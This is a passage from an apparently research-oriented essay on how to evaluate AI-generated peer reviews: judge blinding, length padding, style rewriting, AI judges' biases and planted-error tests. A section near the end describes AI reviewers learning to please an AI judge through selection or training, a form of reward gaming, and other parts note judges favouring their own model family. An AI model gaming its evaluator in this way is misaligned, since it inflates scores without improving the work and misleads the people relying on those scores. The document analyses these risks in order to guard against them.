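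*k* / (*k* + 1.47)

of the variation in the averages. That is 41% with one judge and 58% with two, and it takes six judges to reach 80%.

A study with many reviews can use fewer judges, because their individual opinions tend to cancel out. A preference that all the judges share will still bias the results, however many reviews they rate.

### Five studies

In the AAAI survey, Biswas and colleagues attached a separate questionnaire to each review, human or AI, so nobody had to rate both kinds. Respondents marked their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. The AI reviews, written with GPT-5, scored better than the human reviews by 0.67 points for identifying technical errors, 0.61 for raising points the reader hadn't considered and 0.48 for thoroughness. They scored worse by 0.38 points for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 for making technical errors of their own. The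 survey drew many responses overall, but only 575 came from authors rating an AI review. All 22,977 papers had an AI review, so those responses cover at most 2.5% of the papers.

Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), in *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, got nearly the opposite answer from life scientists. They contacted 408 authors who had used Review Commons, a service that reviews preprints without deciding whether to publish them. Participants compared an AI review from qed, a commercial system, with the human reviews they had already received, typically three. The 109 authors who rated the reviews from 0 to 5 thought the human ones were more critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based. They rated the AI review about the same as the human reviews for clarity and politeness. Mastboim and Rechavi founded qed and Lemberger runs Review Commons, so the team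 had a stake in both the AI system and the human review service. They treat the numbers only as a guide to trends.

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (*Postgraduate Medical Journal*, 2026) compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. They conclude that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

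Editors judged the AI more favorably. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of which the journal had accepted, along with their 77 human reviews. They used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to produce 41 AI reviews, one per manuscript and one repeat. Two editors scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities, for a maximum of 14, without knowing its source. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 and the human reviews 11.4. The AI did significantly better on six qualities according to the article's table, though the text gives the number as five. Politeness was the only quality on which the AI and human reviews were level.

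*Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports preliminary results from a larger comparison that the *BMJ* has begun. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, each reviewed the same five submissions, which also had two human reviews each. One experienced editor rated all 35 reviews on the Review Quality Instrument, a standard form with eight questions scored from 1 to 5. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, against 2.70 for the human reviews. They also scored higher for comments on writing, tables and figures (3.72 against 1.80) and for constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). These gaps are large, but one editor's ratings of ten human reviews are weak evidence.

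| Study | Judges | Human baseline | Source hidden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | Authors and committee members | Single reviews | No | AI higher on 6 of 9 criteria |
| Lemberger and colleagues | 109 authors | Typically three reviews together | No | Humans higher on 5 of 7 |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Two editors | Single reviews | Yes | AI higher on 6 of 7 |
| Alahdab and colleagues | One editor | Single reviews | Not described | AI higher on at least 3 of 8 |

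### Why the answers differ

The kind of judge doesn't explain much of the verdict by itself. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally say no when asked whether AI reviews are better. But authors in the AAAI survey favoured the AI reviews, and by wider margins than committee members did. Authors in both surveys knew which review was the AI's, so a difference in blinding can't explain why the two groups of authors disagreed.

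The difference in baseline probably explains more. AAAI authors rated one review at a time, while Review Commons authors compared the AI review with several human reviews at once. As in the hospital case, an AI review can match or beat each human review and still fall short of all three together. The baseline explains the AI's low marks for insight less well, unless authors judged the whole panel by its most insightful reviewer.

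Verdicts may also have affected the ratings. Human reviewers at AAAI scored the papers, but the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so authors could not resent them for recommending rejection. Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors about four specific qualities of reviews, using a scale from −2 to 2, as in the AAAI survey. On average, authors rated reviews that recommended rejection about 1.1 points lower than those that recommended acceptance. Suppose 70% of human reviews recommend rejection, and authors treat a review without a verdict as halfway between the two kinds. The AI review would then gain (0.7 − 0.5) × 1.1, or about 0.2 points, even if it were no better. That would account for a fair part of its lead on some criteria, but not all of it. Authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough even when AAAI had accepted their paper.

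The AAAI survey's overall averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review half a point lower than committee members did, the overall average would favour the AI by 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.29), or 0.18 points, even if neither group saw any difference between the two kinds of review. The separate results for authors and committee members are better to use because they avoid this problem.

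The work of responding to reviews can't explain why the two groups of authors disagreed. Li points out that AAAI authors didn't have to answer the AI review point by point. Neither did the Review Commons authors, who received theirs after the human reviews and knew it couldn't affect their manuscript. If authors dislike reviews that make work for them, not having to respond should have helped the AI in both surveys.

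The AI reviewers also differed. The AAAI system used GPT-5 in several stages, while Lemberger and colleagues used version 1.0 of qed, which its developers have since replaced. Nobody can say how much of the difference this explains without testing both systems on the same papers.

The studies' results conflict less once you compare the questions the judges were given. Review Commons authors found the AI less insightful, Rajakumar and colleagues say it lacks insight, and the most common complaint in the AAAI survey was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. The cardiology form had no question about insight or this kind of judgement. Three of its seven qualities were balance, politeness and conclusiveness, and none covered whether the review had found a serious flaw, so a review of the hospital paper could miss T and still score 14 out of 14. Zancanaro and colleagues describe sending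 the editors the reviews but don't mention sending the manuscripts, which an editor would need to judge how accurate a review was.

The full *BMJ* study should be more informative about judges. It will cover 200 submissions to four journals, with ratings from a second editor and a survey of the authors. Since editors and authors will assess reviews of the same manuscripts, any difference between their assessments can't be due to the papers or the AI models.

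### Three things to hide from a judge

Researchers can hide three facts from a judge: which AI system wrote a review, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and what the study expects to find. Hiding the system stops judges from favouring a company they like. Hiding whether a person or an AI wrote the review stops them from acting on a general opinion of AI. Judges who can guess the expected result may lean toward it without meaning to.

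*ScholarPeer* hides only which AI system wrote each review. Its judges read the human reviews, labelled as human, to set the baseline, so they know that an AI wrote everything they score. They also have a good idea of the study's purpose, because the instructions tell them to look for what the humans might have missed. This does little harm when they compare two AI reviewers, because a prejudice for or against AI would affect both. It matters much more for the claim that an AI review is better than the best human one.

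The three editors in King and Worthington's study, by contrast, didn't know that AI had written anything. In the NeurIPS study, Goldberg and colleagues hid the purpose of one experiment by telling participants only that their ratings would help researchers understand how people evaluate reviews.

Researchers can't correct for a lack of blinding afterwards, because they don't know which way it biases the ratings. Zancanaro and colleagues think editors who recognised an AI review would probably favour it as a novelty. In the AAAI survey, 57.8% of respondents said they had expected AI reviews to be useful and 16.8% said they hadn't, although they answered after reading one.

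Livaudais and Iourovitski, in *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, found the opposite effect. In 2024, they collected reviews of 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning, written by people, by AI tools, or by people working with those tools. Another 73 people rated the reviews from 0 to 5. The researchers told half of these raters beforehand that AI might have been involved, and also asked them to pick out the AI reviews. That half gave an average score of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from the others.

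That drop of 0.7 is larger than the gap between the human reviews (3.3) and the best AI tool working alone (3.8), which the researchers had developed themselves. But suspicion may not account for the whole drop, because the informed raters were also asked to look for signs of AI, which may make people read more critically. A cleaner test would tell one group about the AI without asking them to look for it.

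The raters were bad at spotting AI reviews, with an accuracy of 39%. Guessing would give 50% if they chose between human and AI, or 33% if they could also choose a mixture of the two. Either way, the researchers' statistical test found no sign that the raters could tell the difference. The AI reviews came from GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the researchers' own tool, so the result is weak evidence of how recognisable a 2026 model's reviews are.

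Poor detection protects a comparison even when the judges are prejudiced. Suppose a judge takes *B* points off any review that seems to be by an AI, and identifies both kinds of review correctly with probability *p*. An AI review then loses *pB* on average and a human review loses (1 − *p*)*B*, so the bias against the AI is

(2*p* − 1)*B*.

If *B* is 0.7 and *p* is 80%, the AI review loses 0.42 points relative to the human review. If *p* is 50%, the penalty falls equally on both kinds of review, which removes the bias but leaves every score lower than it should be.

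Knowing about the AI can change how people write reviews as well as how they rate them. Livaudais and Iourovitski also told half of the human reviewers that their reviews might be combined with AI output, whether or not this was true. Reviews from that half scored 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the rest. A study that asks for new human reviews should therefore report what it told the reviewers. Reviews from a journal's files avoid this problem because nobody wrote them to be compared with an AI's.

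### What gives an AI review away

Removing the name from a review does little to hide its source if the review looks like the work of a language model. Zancanaro and colleagues list usual signs such as bullet points, numbered lists within lists, headings for strengths and weaknesses, and formulaic openings. A steady, courteous tone and sheer length are also clues. Human reviewers leave traces too, such as abrupt remarks, typing errors or references to their experience in the field.

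The qed system displays a paper's claims as a tree, with the gaps it has found marked on each one. Lemberger and colleagues say this layout is partly meant to make it obvious that a machine wrote the review. That's a good policy for a product that authors use, but it rules out a blinded comparison unless somebody rewrites the output.

A review's content can also reveal whether an AI wrote it. All 41 AI reviews in the cardiology study recommended major revision or rejection. Nine of the 77 human reviews recommended acceptance or minor revision, so every lenient recommendation came from a human. Removing the recommendations would have hidden this clue, but then the editors couldn't have scored how clear the recommendations were.

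A judge working at home can also paste a review into a detector such as Pangram, which caught nearly every fully AI-written review in the tests by Saha and colleagues. Researchers can ask judges not to do this, but should also run a detector on their disguised reviews beforehand if the study depends on blinding. If the detector still easily tells the AI reviews from the human ones, an attentive person may be able to as well.

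### Padding a review

Presentation can change a rating even if the judge doesn't know who wrote the review. As part of the NeurIPS study, Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised trial to see whether people prefer longer reviews. They picked ten reviews of ten papers and made a longer version of each without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out what the reviewer had ticked on the form. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

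Each of 458 experienced reviewers and senior committee members then rated the short or long version of one review, with the paper supplied. None of them had handled that paper at the conference, so they hadn't seen the original review.

| | Effect of padding |
|---|---|
| Overall quality (seven-point scale) | +0.56 |
| Coverage (five-point scale) | +0.83 |
| Constructiveness (five-point scale) | +0.37 |
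| Support for its claims (five-point scale) | +0.31 |
| Understanding of the paper (five-point scale) | +0.25 |

With padding, the overall average rose from 3.73 to 4.29. The increase was somewhat smaller among senior committee members, whose job is closest to an editor's, than among ordinary reviewers (0.39 against 0.58), but only 124 senior members took part.

This is strong evidence because the versions were randomly assigned and made the same criticisms. It is also a reason to be cautious about using thoroughness as a criterion. In the AAAI survey, the AI reviews led on thoroughness by 0.48 points, less than padding alone added to coverage in this trial. The questions were not identical, and length doesn't always help, since many AAAI respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long. People who only have to rate a review may like length more than people who have to act on it.

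The trial also gives a rough idea of how much length might matter in the cardiology study. A padded review beat the short version 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If ratings follow a bell curve, padding raised them by an average of about 0.5 standard deviations (solving Φ(*d*/√2) = 0.64 for *d*). In the cardiology study, the AI reviews led by 1.85 points (before rounding), or about 1.1 standard deviations. If they were about three times as long as the human reviews, length could account for nearly half of that lead. This only indicates how large the problem could be, because Zancanaro and colleagues describe no limit on length, and length may affect the editors' scores differently.

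The best remedy is to give human and AI reviewers the same word limit before they write. Cutting reviews afterwards forces somebody to choose which criticisms to drop, and a careless choice could remove T and leave V. If the human reviews are already written, researchers can limit each AI review to the length of the human review it will be compared with. They can also compare only pairs that happen to be similar in length, as King and Worthington did. But such pairs tend to contain unusually long human reviews or unusually short AI ones, so the results may not apply to typical reviews of either kind.

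### Rewriting reviews in one style

Zancanaro and colleagues did the most to disguise their reviews. Two investigators rewrote all 118 by hand into one template. They removed bullet points, standardized the section headings, broke up overly systematic lists and rephrased wording that sounded like a language model. But the investigators knew which reviews were the AI's, and most of the features they removed were typical of AI writing. The AI reviews may therefore have been edited more than the human ones, and no second team checked whether the editing had changed their meaning.

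Rewriting can remove information that makes a review useful. Suppose the AI review of the hospital paper says that twelve patients in the test data have the same identification numbers as patients in the training data. If a rewriter shortens this to "there may be some leakage between the datasets", the judge can't check the claim, and the authors wouldn't know where to look. A template that sorts comments by section also loses information, because a reviewer who puts the leak first has told the editor that it is the most important problem.

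Tone can also carry meaning. If a paper does report error bars, a reviewer who writes "I may have missed it, but I couldn't find any error bars" has made a much smaller mistake than one who writes "The authors fail to report error bars". A rewriter who makes both reviews equally confident turns the first reviewer's doubt into a false claim. A rewriter can also make a review look better than it was by fixing a confused sentence.

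Reviews should be rewritten to remove the effect of layout if the study compares how well reviewers understand papers, but not if it compares how useful authors find the reviews. Authors normally receive a review with its original headings and layout, and if these help them find the important points, they are part of the review's value. Clarity was one of the two qualities on which the Review Commons authors rated the AI level with human reviewers, and a common template would have hidden some of that clarity.

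A study can measure both by showing each review in two styles, with different judges for each version. These average scores are invented:

| | In a human style | In an AI style |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer's content | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| AI reviewer's content | 5.4 | 6.0 |

When both reviews keep their original styles, the AI review leads by 1.0. Reading down either column shows that content accounts for 0.4 of this lead, and reading across either row shows that style accounts for 0.6. King and Worthington had Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI style, a combination that most studies leave out, and it didn't help the human reviewers. They didn't try the reverse, putting the AI's criticisms into a hurried human's prose.

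The two reviews that keep their original style should also be rewritten, each in that same style. Otherwise the judges compare edited reviews with unedited ones, and any damage from the editing looks like an effect of style. Someone who doesn't know who wrote each review should then list the criticisms in each version and check that the rewriting hasn't added any, removed any or made any vaguer.

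### Asking judges to guess

The simplest check on blinding is to ask judges which review they think the AI wrote. Zancanaro and colleagues didn't report doing this, and they acknowledge that their editors may have recognised some of the AI reviews. Judges should guess only after giving their ratings. If they know the question is coming, they may spend their time looking for clues, as the informed raters did in Livaudais and Iourovitski's study.

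Judges can be asked separately which review they think the AI wrote and which they prefer. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) did this with medical case reports rather than peer reviews. Thirty-two clinicians each compared five pairs of reports, with one report in each pair written by an AI and the other already published. The separate answers let the researchers distinguish recognition from preference.

It counted the guesses less well. It treated clinicians as unable to tell the reports apart consistently if they got three or fewer of their five pairs right, and most of them did. But if every clinician could recognise the AI's report 65% of the time, 57% of them would still get three or fewer right. Pooling the guesses gives a much more sensitive test. At 65% accuracy, about 104 of the 160 guesses would be right, compared with 80 by chance, with a standard deviation of about six.

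Researchers can also compare the ratings of judges who guessed right with those of judges who guessed wrong. If the AI's lead is about the same in both groups, recognition probably didn't create it. A difference is harder to interpret, because judges may base their guesses on the quality of the reviews. Some may assume that the better review is the AI's, so a good AI review would lead them to guess correctly even if it were perfectly disguised. Others may attribute every good point to a human.

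It therefore helps to ask judges why they thought a review was the AI's. If many of them mention headings or stock phrases, the researchers can remove those cues and repeat the comparison with new judges. If they say that no human referee would have checked every figure, they recognized the AI by the content of its review, which the researchers couldn't hide without removing some of the criticisms they want to compare.

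## Can an AI model stand in for the expert judge?

Most large comparisons use an AI judge because experts don't have the time. *ScholarPeer* compared its reviewer with 22 others on 1,786 papers, counting the same system on a different model as a separate reviewer. At half an hour per pair, experts would need almost 20,000 hours to judge the roughly 39,000 pairs of reviews, 42 times as long as the experts in Kim and colleagues' study worked. An AI judge can also repeat the whole test with the same instructions.

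An AI judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for an AI dental-hygiene coach, describes earlier work in which two small models gave highly repeatable ratings that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Researchers validate a judge by asking experts to rate a sample of the same reviews under the same rubric, then measuring how well the two sets of ratings match.

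### Three validations

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, describe a system that revises rejected papers in response to AI reviews. They validated their judge of reviews on 100 papers, as the ScholarPeer researchers did.

| Study | What the experts and the AI both rated | How well they matched |
|---|---|---|
| *ScholarPeer* | AI reviews of 100 papers | Correlation 0.53; agreement 88%; kappa 0.76 |
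| Vats and colleagues | AI reviews of 100 papers, on three criteria | Correlation 0.84; agreement 92%; kappa 0.81 |
| Kim and colleagues | 908 criticisms from human and AI reviews | Agreement 87.9% on correctness, 56.7% on significance, 85.6% on evidence |

A correlation of 0.53 means that the judge's scores account for about 28% (0.53²) of the variation in the experts' scores. This is a better result than it seems, because experts are inconsistent themselves. In the NeurIPS study by Goldberg and colleagues, the part of a review's quality that raters agreed on explained about 40% of the variation in one person's ratings, so even a judge that measured it perfectly would have correlated with those ratings at only 0.63 (√0.40). However, ScholarPeer's comparisons included both very good and very bad AI reviewers, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

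The 88% agreement and kappa of 0.76 imply chance agreement of 50%, which fits a choice between two reviews in random order. But kappa depends on how you label the choices. Suppose the experts and the judge each prefer ScholarPeer's review in 80% of pairs. If you record their choices as "first" or "second", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.76. If you record them as "ScholarPeer" or "the other reviewer", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% and kappa falls to 0.63. GPT-5.5, which almost always chose the AI review in King and Worthington's study, would get about 0.73 by the first method and zero by the second.

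*ScholarPeer* also compares its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two Gemini models. The two Geminis' H-Max scores correlated with each other at 0.81, while Claude's correlated with theirs at 0.62 and 0.66. By this measure Claude was closer to the Geminis than to the experts. In side-by-side choices it was closer to the experts, agreeing with them 88% of the time and with the Geminis 77% to 79%. Because the two measures point in different directions, it's hard to say how human-like Claude's judgment was.

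Vats and colleagues report the highest correlation, 0.84, but their judge had an easier task. It checked how far a review overlapped with the human reviews, whether it invented facts, and whether its verdict matched both the human consensus and its own criticisms. Two of these three criteria largely measure resemblance to the human reviews. In the invented hospital case, a review that found the leaked test data (T) would get no overlap credit for it. Their side-by-side win rates came from a different judge, modelled on ScholarPeer's, so the 0.84 doesn't validate them.

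Kim and colleagues found that two experts agreed with each other 85.8%, 59.9% and 88.0% of the time on the three questions, so the AI rater, Claude Opus 4.7, did about as well as a second expert. Matching a second expert is a modest standard when experts disagree a lot. For example, *The Alien Space of Science*, a 2026 study, used an AI judge to compare AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. As with the novelty assessments that Afzal and colleagues tested, a judge that always sided with the majority would produce this pattern whether or not the majority was right. The sample was also only ten pairs of reports.

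### How agreement can hide a bias

A judge can agree with experts on average and still favour AI reviews. Suppose experts consider 60 of 100 AI reviews and 60 of 100 human reviews good, and two AI judges each get 20 reviews of each kind wrong. Judge A's mistakes go equally in both directions, so it also rates 60 of each kind good. Judge B calls 20 bad AI reviews good and 20 good human reviews bad, so it rates 80 AI reviews good but only 40 human reviews.

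| | AI reviews called good | Human reviews called good | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60 | 60 | – |
| Judge A | 60 | 60 | 80% |
| Judge B | 80 | 40 | 80% |

Judge B gives the AI a 40-point lead that doesn't exist, yet its agreement with the experts is as high as Judge A's. To detect this, researchers have to compare the judge's errors on the two kinds of review:

bias = (judge − experts, on AI reviews) − (judge − experts, on human reviews)

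Judge B's bias is therefore 20 − (−20) = 40 points. A judge that was equally generous to AI and human reviews would have a bias of zero. The validations in *ScholarPeer* and by Vats and colleagues couldn't reveal this kind of bias, because the experts rated only AI reviews.

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge on literature reviews, which summarise a field, rather than on peer reviews. The researchers first recruited 105 people who had experience of writing AI papers to compare anonymous drafts side by side on topics they knew. AI systems won only 23% of the decisive comparisons with human drafts. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, then judged 500 of the comparisons. The researchers converted both sets of choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and rise with wins, especially against strong opponents.

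| | Rating from experts | Rating from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1669 (1st of 10) | 310 (8th of 10) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 (2nd) | 2490 (1st) |

The judge's ranking correlates with the experts' at 0.97 when it covers only the nine AI systems, but at 0.64 when it includes the human drafts. Zhao and colleagues report a lower correlation still, 0.47. A researcher who had validated this judge only on AI systems would have trusted it too much. The judge was Qwen3-235B, an older model, but the researchers found that judges built on GPT, Claude and Llama also needed correcting.

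The benchmark built by Kim and colleagues suggests a bias that differs even between AI reviewers. These are the shares of criticisms rated fully positive, meaning correct, significant and well supported:

| AI reviewer | Experts | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The order is the same, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini grew from 10 points to 36. The benchmark leaves out four of the original papers, but that could have raised GPT-5.2's expert figure to about 63% at most. For the figure to reach 88.9%, the AI judge must have given the top level of significance to at least that share of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the experts gave it to only about 68% of the ones they considered correct. Unless the benchmark used much better reviews, the judge rated significance far more generously than the experts did.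 It agreed with them on significance nearly as much as two experts agreed with each other, but when it erred, it apparently tended to rate criticisms too highly.

That alone doesn't show a bias towards AI reviews, since the judge may rate human criticisms just as generously. The 908 criticisms with two expert ratings came from both human and AI reviewers, so they could be used to check this.

### Where a bias could come from

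One possible source is a preference for text written by AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their judge mistook fluency for quality. Studies of AI reviewers disagree about this preference. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a finding that AI reviewers rate papers written by language models above those written by people. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-written reviews scored papers more generously than human reviews did, but did not favor papers written with AI help over other papers. Both findings could be true if text written entirely by a model differs more from human prose than text written with a model's help.

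To test the effect of rewriting directly, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source text of 60 ICLR papers, each with an AI review, and had it rewrite each paper without new experiments. AI reviewers then scored both versions. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the new versions scored 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Most changes were stylistic, such as adding words like "may" and "robust", but the model also added interpretations that the results didn't support. No human reviewers scored the versions, so some of the gain may reflect clearer writing. The experiment also didn't test AI judges of reviews. In the nearest equivalent for reviews, King and Worthington's AI judge rated human reviews no higher after Claude had rewritten them in an AI style.

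A judge may also prefer text from its own model family. Baumann and colleagues used GPT models to rewrite the papers, and GPT reviewers tended to raise the rewritten papers' scores more than Claude did. In *LitReview Arena*, the Qwen judge's ranking of the AI systems differed from the experts' in only two places, and each time a Qwen system moved up one position.

ScholarPeer ran on Gemini and its judge was Claude. Here is how often it beat other systems, none of which could search the web:

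| Opponent | Opponent runs on Claude | Opponent runs on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| A single call to the model | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| AI Scientist v2 | 64.7% | 81.3% |
| Agent Review | 56.8% | 80.2% |

Two of the three opponents did much better when they ran on Claude, the judge's own model. Claude may write better reviews in those systems, or the judge may have favoured them. When the researchers swapped the roles, Gemini judged two systems that both ran on Claude, so the test couldn't reveal a preference for one model family. The earlier version of *ScholarPeer* allows a better check, because both judges scored reviews that each model wrote in a single call. Claude rated its own reviews 0.04 points above Gemini's, and Gemini rated its own 0.25 points above Claude's. Both gaps are much smaller than ScholarPeer's lead of about 1.6 points.

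An AI judge can also give too much credit to fluent but generic reviews. The judge built by Vats and colleagues originally scored reviews on specific, non-trivial technical criticism, but the researchers left this criterion out of the total because every system scored at least 0.95 on it. They concluded that current models easily produce such criticism, but the judge may also have failed to distinguish criticism that sounds specific from criticism that is useful. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Adding a detail from the paper makes such a question sound tailored to it.

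Length doesn't explain why ScholarPeer's reviews did well with its AI judge. They averaged 597 words, while human reviews averaged 788 and those from DeepReviewer-14B, which ScholarPeer beat easily, averaged 2,156.

The hardest problem to detect is a blind spot that the judge shares with the AI reviewer. Suppose each fails to notice leaked test data in 40% of the papers that have it. If they miss it independently, the judge will notice 60% of the reviewer's omissions. If the judge misses the leak in 80% of the papers where the reviewer missed it, the judge will notice only 20% of the omissions. The judge may also reject the criticism as false when a human reviewer makes it.

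An H-Max judge can learn about a flaw from the human reviews, but a judge comparing two AI reviews has only those reviews and the paper. In one such comparison, ScholarPeer accepted a false mathematical assumption about functions on a sphere, but the Stanford reviewer caught the error. If both had missed it, the judge might have missed it too, and then neither would have lost credit.

### What the remedies leave in place

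Using a judge from another family, as King and Worthington did, reduces the risk that a model will favour its own reviews, but it doesn't remove preferences that all the models share. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes that researchers have linked self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. Text from another company's model may also be familiar. In *LitReview Arena*, Qwen's overall choices matched those of DeepSeek, another company's model, 75% of the time, but matched the experts' only 61% of the time, although the two figures treat ties differently.

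Averaging the scores of several judges can reduce the errors particular to each. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families agreed with human raters more closely than one large model did. But if the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.6, averaging ten judges still leaves 0.6 + 0.4/10 = 64% of a single judge's error variance. Baumann and colleagues make the same argument about AI reviewers, whose shared errors don't cancel out the way the errors of varied human reviewers partly do.

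They also compared average human and AI scores as predictors of acceptance for 8,015 ICLR papers. An accepted paper had a higher human score than a rejected one 82% of the time, and a higher AI score 71% of the time. But the comparison favours the human scores because the conference used them to make its decisions.

Requiring the judge to quote the paper, as *ScholarPeer* does, helps most with factual errors. If a review claims that a paper has no error bars, a quotation that mentions them would refute it (U). But a quotation can't prove that something is missing, or show how much a true criticism matters. The requirement may also favour AI reviews, because they often make the evidence easier to find. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT's reviews referred to figures, tables, sections and equations far more often than human reviews did.

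The prompt for ScholarPeer's H-Max judge also labels which review is the AI's. Swapping the labels on the same human and AI reviews could measure the effect of this. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* used a similar method, changing only a statement about how AI had contributed to a paper before six AI reviewers assessed it.

The most useful remedy is to have experts check a sample of both human and AI reviews and use it to correct the judge. For each kind of review,

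corrected average = judge's average on all reviews + average of (expert − judge) on the checked sample

For Judge B, the correction gives 80 − 20 = 60 for the AI reviews and 40 + 20 = 60 for the human ones, so the false lead disappears. The correction works whether the bias comes from style, model family or an unidentified source. It can't correct preferences that the experts share with the judge, or reveal flaws that both miss.

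The correction still needs a fair number of experts. With the best weighting of the two sets of ratings, and a judge that has rated a very large number of reviews, *n* expert ratings give an average as precise as

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

expert ratings would without the judge, where *r* is the correlation between judge and experts. At 0.53, 100 expert ratings are worth 139. At 0.84, they are worth 340. A judge like ScholarPeer's therefore saves much less expert time than its 39,000 comparisons suggest, at least if the aim is to know what experts would think on average.

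Zhao and colleagues instead showed the judge expert ratings from past comparisons with a similar structure or topic, along with research gaps that experts had identified. This raised the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.47 to 0.79. They warn that such a judge could entrench the experts' preference for familiar styles or fashionable topics.

### When the reviewer learns to please the judge

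All these remedies become less reliable once developers use the judge to improve their reviewer. Suppose a developer generates ten versions of each review and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chosen version will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale. With a correlation of 0.53 between the judge's scores and the experts' ratings, the experts' ratings would rise by only 0.53 × 1.54 = 0.82 standard deviations, just over half the improvement on the judge's scale.

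Training can widen this gap, because the AI reviewer learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. Wu and colleagues describe several AI reviewers trained on automatic rewards. The rewards for one of them, REMOR, include credit for criticism, relevance and actionable suggestions. If a judge gives too much credit for suggestions that only sound actionable, training will tend to produce more of them.

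Vats and colleagues found a similar gap when their system revised 30 papers using feedback from their own AI reviewer. That reviewer scored the best version of each paper an average of 1.16 points higher than the original. The Stanford reviewer, whose reviews the system never received, gave a gain of 0.65. The papers probably improved, since both scores rose, but some of the larger gain may come from fitting the papers to the first reviewer's scoring. The two reviewers may also use their scales differently.

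Developers can guard against this by keeping one judge out of training and using it to test the finished reviewer. They also need experts to check a sample of the new reviews, because the old correction is based on the judge's errors on reviews written before the training. If Judge B overrated the original AI reviews by 20 points and overrates the new ones by 35, the old correction would leave a false gain of 15 points.

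## Do better-rated reviews catch more errors and improve papers?

A rating measures a judge's opinion of a review. Authors and editors care more about whether the review exposes mistakes, leads to a better paper or prevents a bad decision. Ratings can go up without any of that happening, as they did when Goldberg and colleagues padded reviews with repeated text. Tests that count the errors found or track what happens to the paper depend much less on the judge's taste.

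### Planted errors

Researchers can insert errors into a paper, give the altered paper to human and AI reviewers, and count how many of the errors each review mentions. Someone still has to decide whether a comment refers to an inserted error, but that is a narrower question than which review is better. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer can't find an inserted error by looking it up online. It could still find the original paper and compare the two versions, so researchers should block access to the original.

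For the hospital paper, they might take a sound version and copy some training patients into its test data. The AI review would score one out of one because it reported the leak (T), and the three human reviews would score zero. The AI's false claim about the error bars (U) wouldn't affect its score.

Brian and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to compare 15 language models with human reviewers of clinical trials. The human results came from a 2008 study, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report. In that study, 607 reviewers assessed three papers without knowing that they contained deliberate errors, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors, and the models found between 53% and 96%. Because the models might have seen such old material in training, Brian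 and colleagues also tested them on randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 99% of the serious errors, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a Russian news report (Гоменюк, 2026).

Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged each review against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written it, which left them little room to favour another Anthropic model. The human baseline is a bigger weakness. The human reviews are at least 18 years old, and no human reviewed the newer papers, so only the 96% can be compared directly with the 27%.

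The 27% is also the rate for a single reviewer. Three reviewers who each found 27% of the errors independently would together find about 61% (1 − 0.73³).

| Added to a panel of three | Errors found in total |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% |
| Another human (27%) | 72% |
| The weakest model (53%) | 82% |
| The best model (96%) | 98% |

In practice, reviewers tend to notice the same easy errors, so the panel would find less than 61% and a fourth human would add less than 11 points. That makes the best model's contribution larger. On this type of error, even the weakest model looks more useful than a fourth human.

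### Why detection rates vary so much

Other planted-error tests have given less impressive results. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and the best of 11 systems found 71. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) put 357 errors into recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) added one flaw to each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one logical error each. None of these tests included human reviewers.

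| Study | Field | Share of errors found by AI |
|---|---|---|
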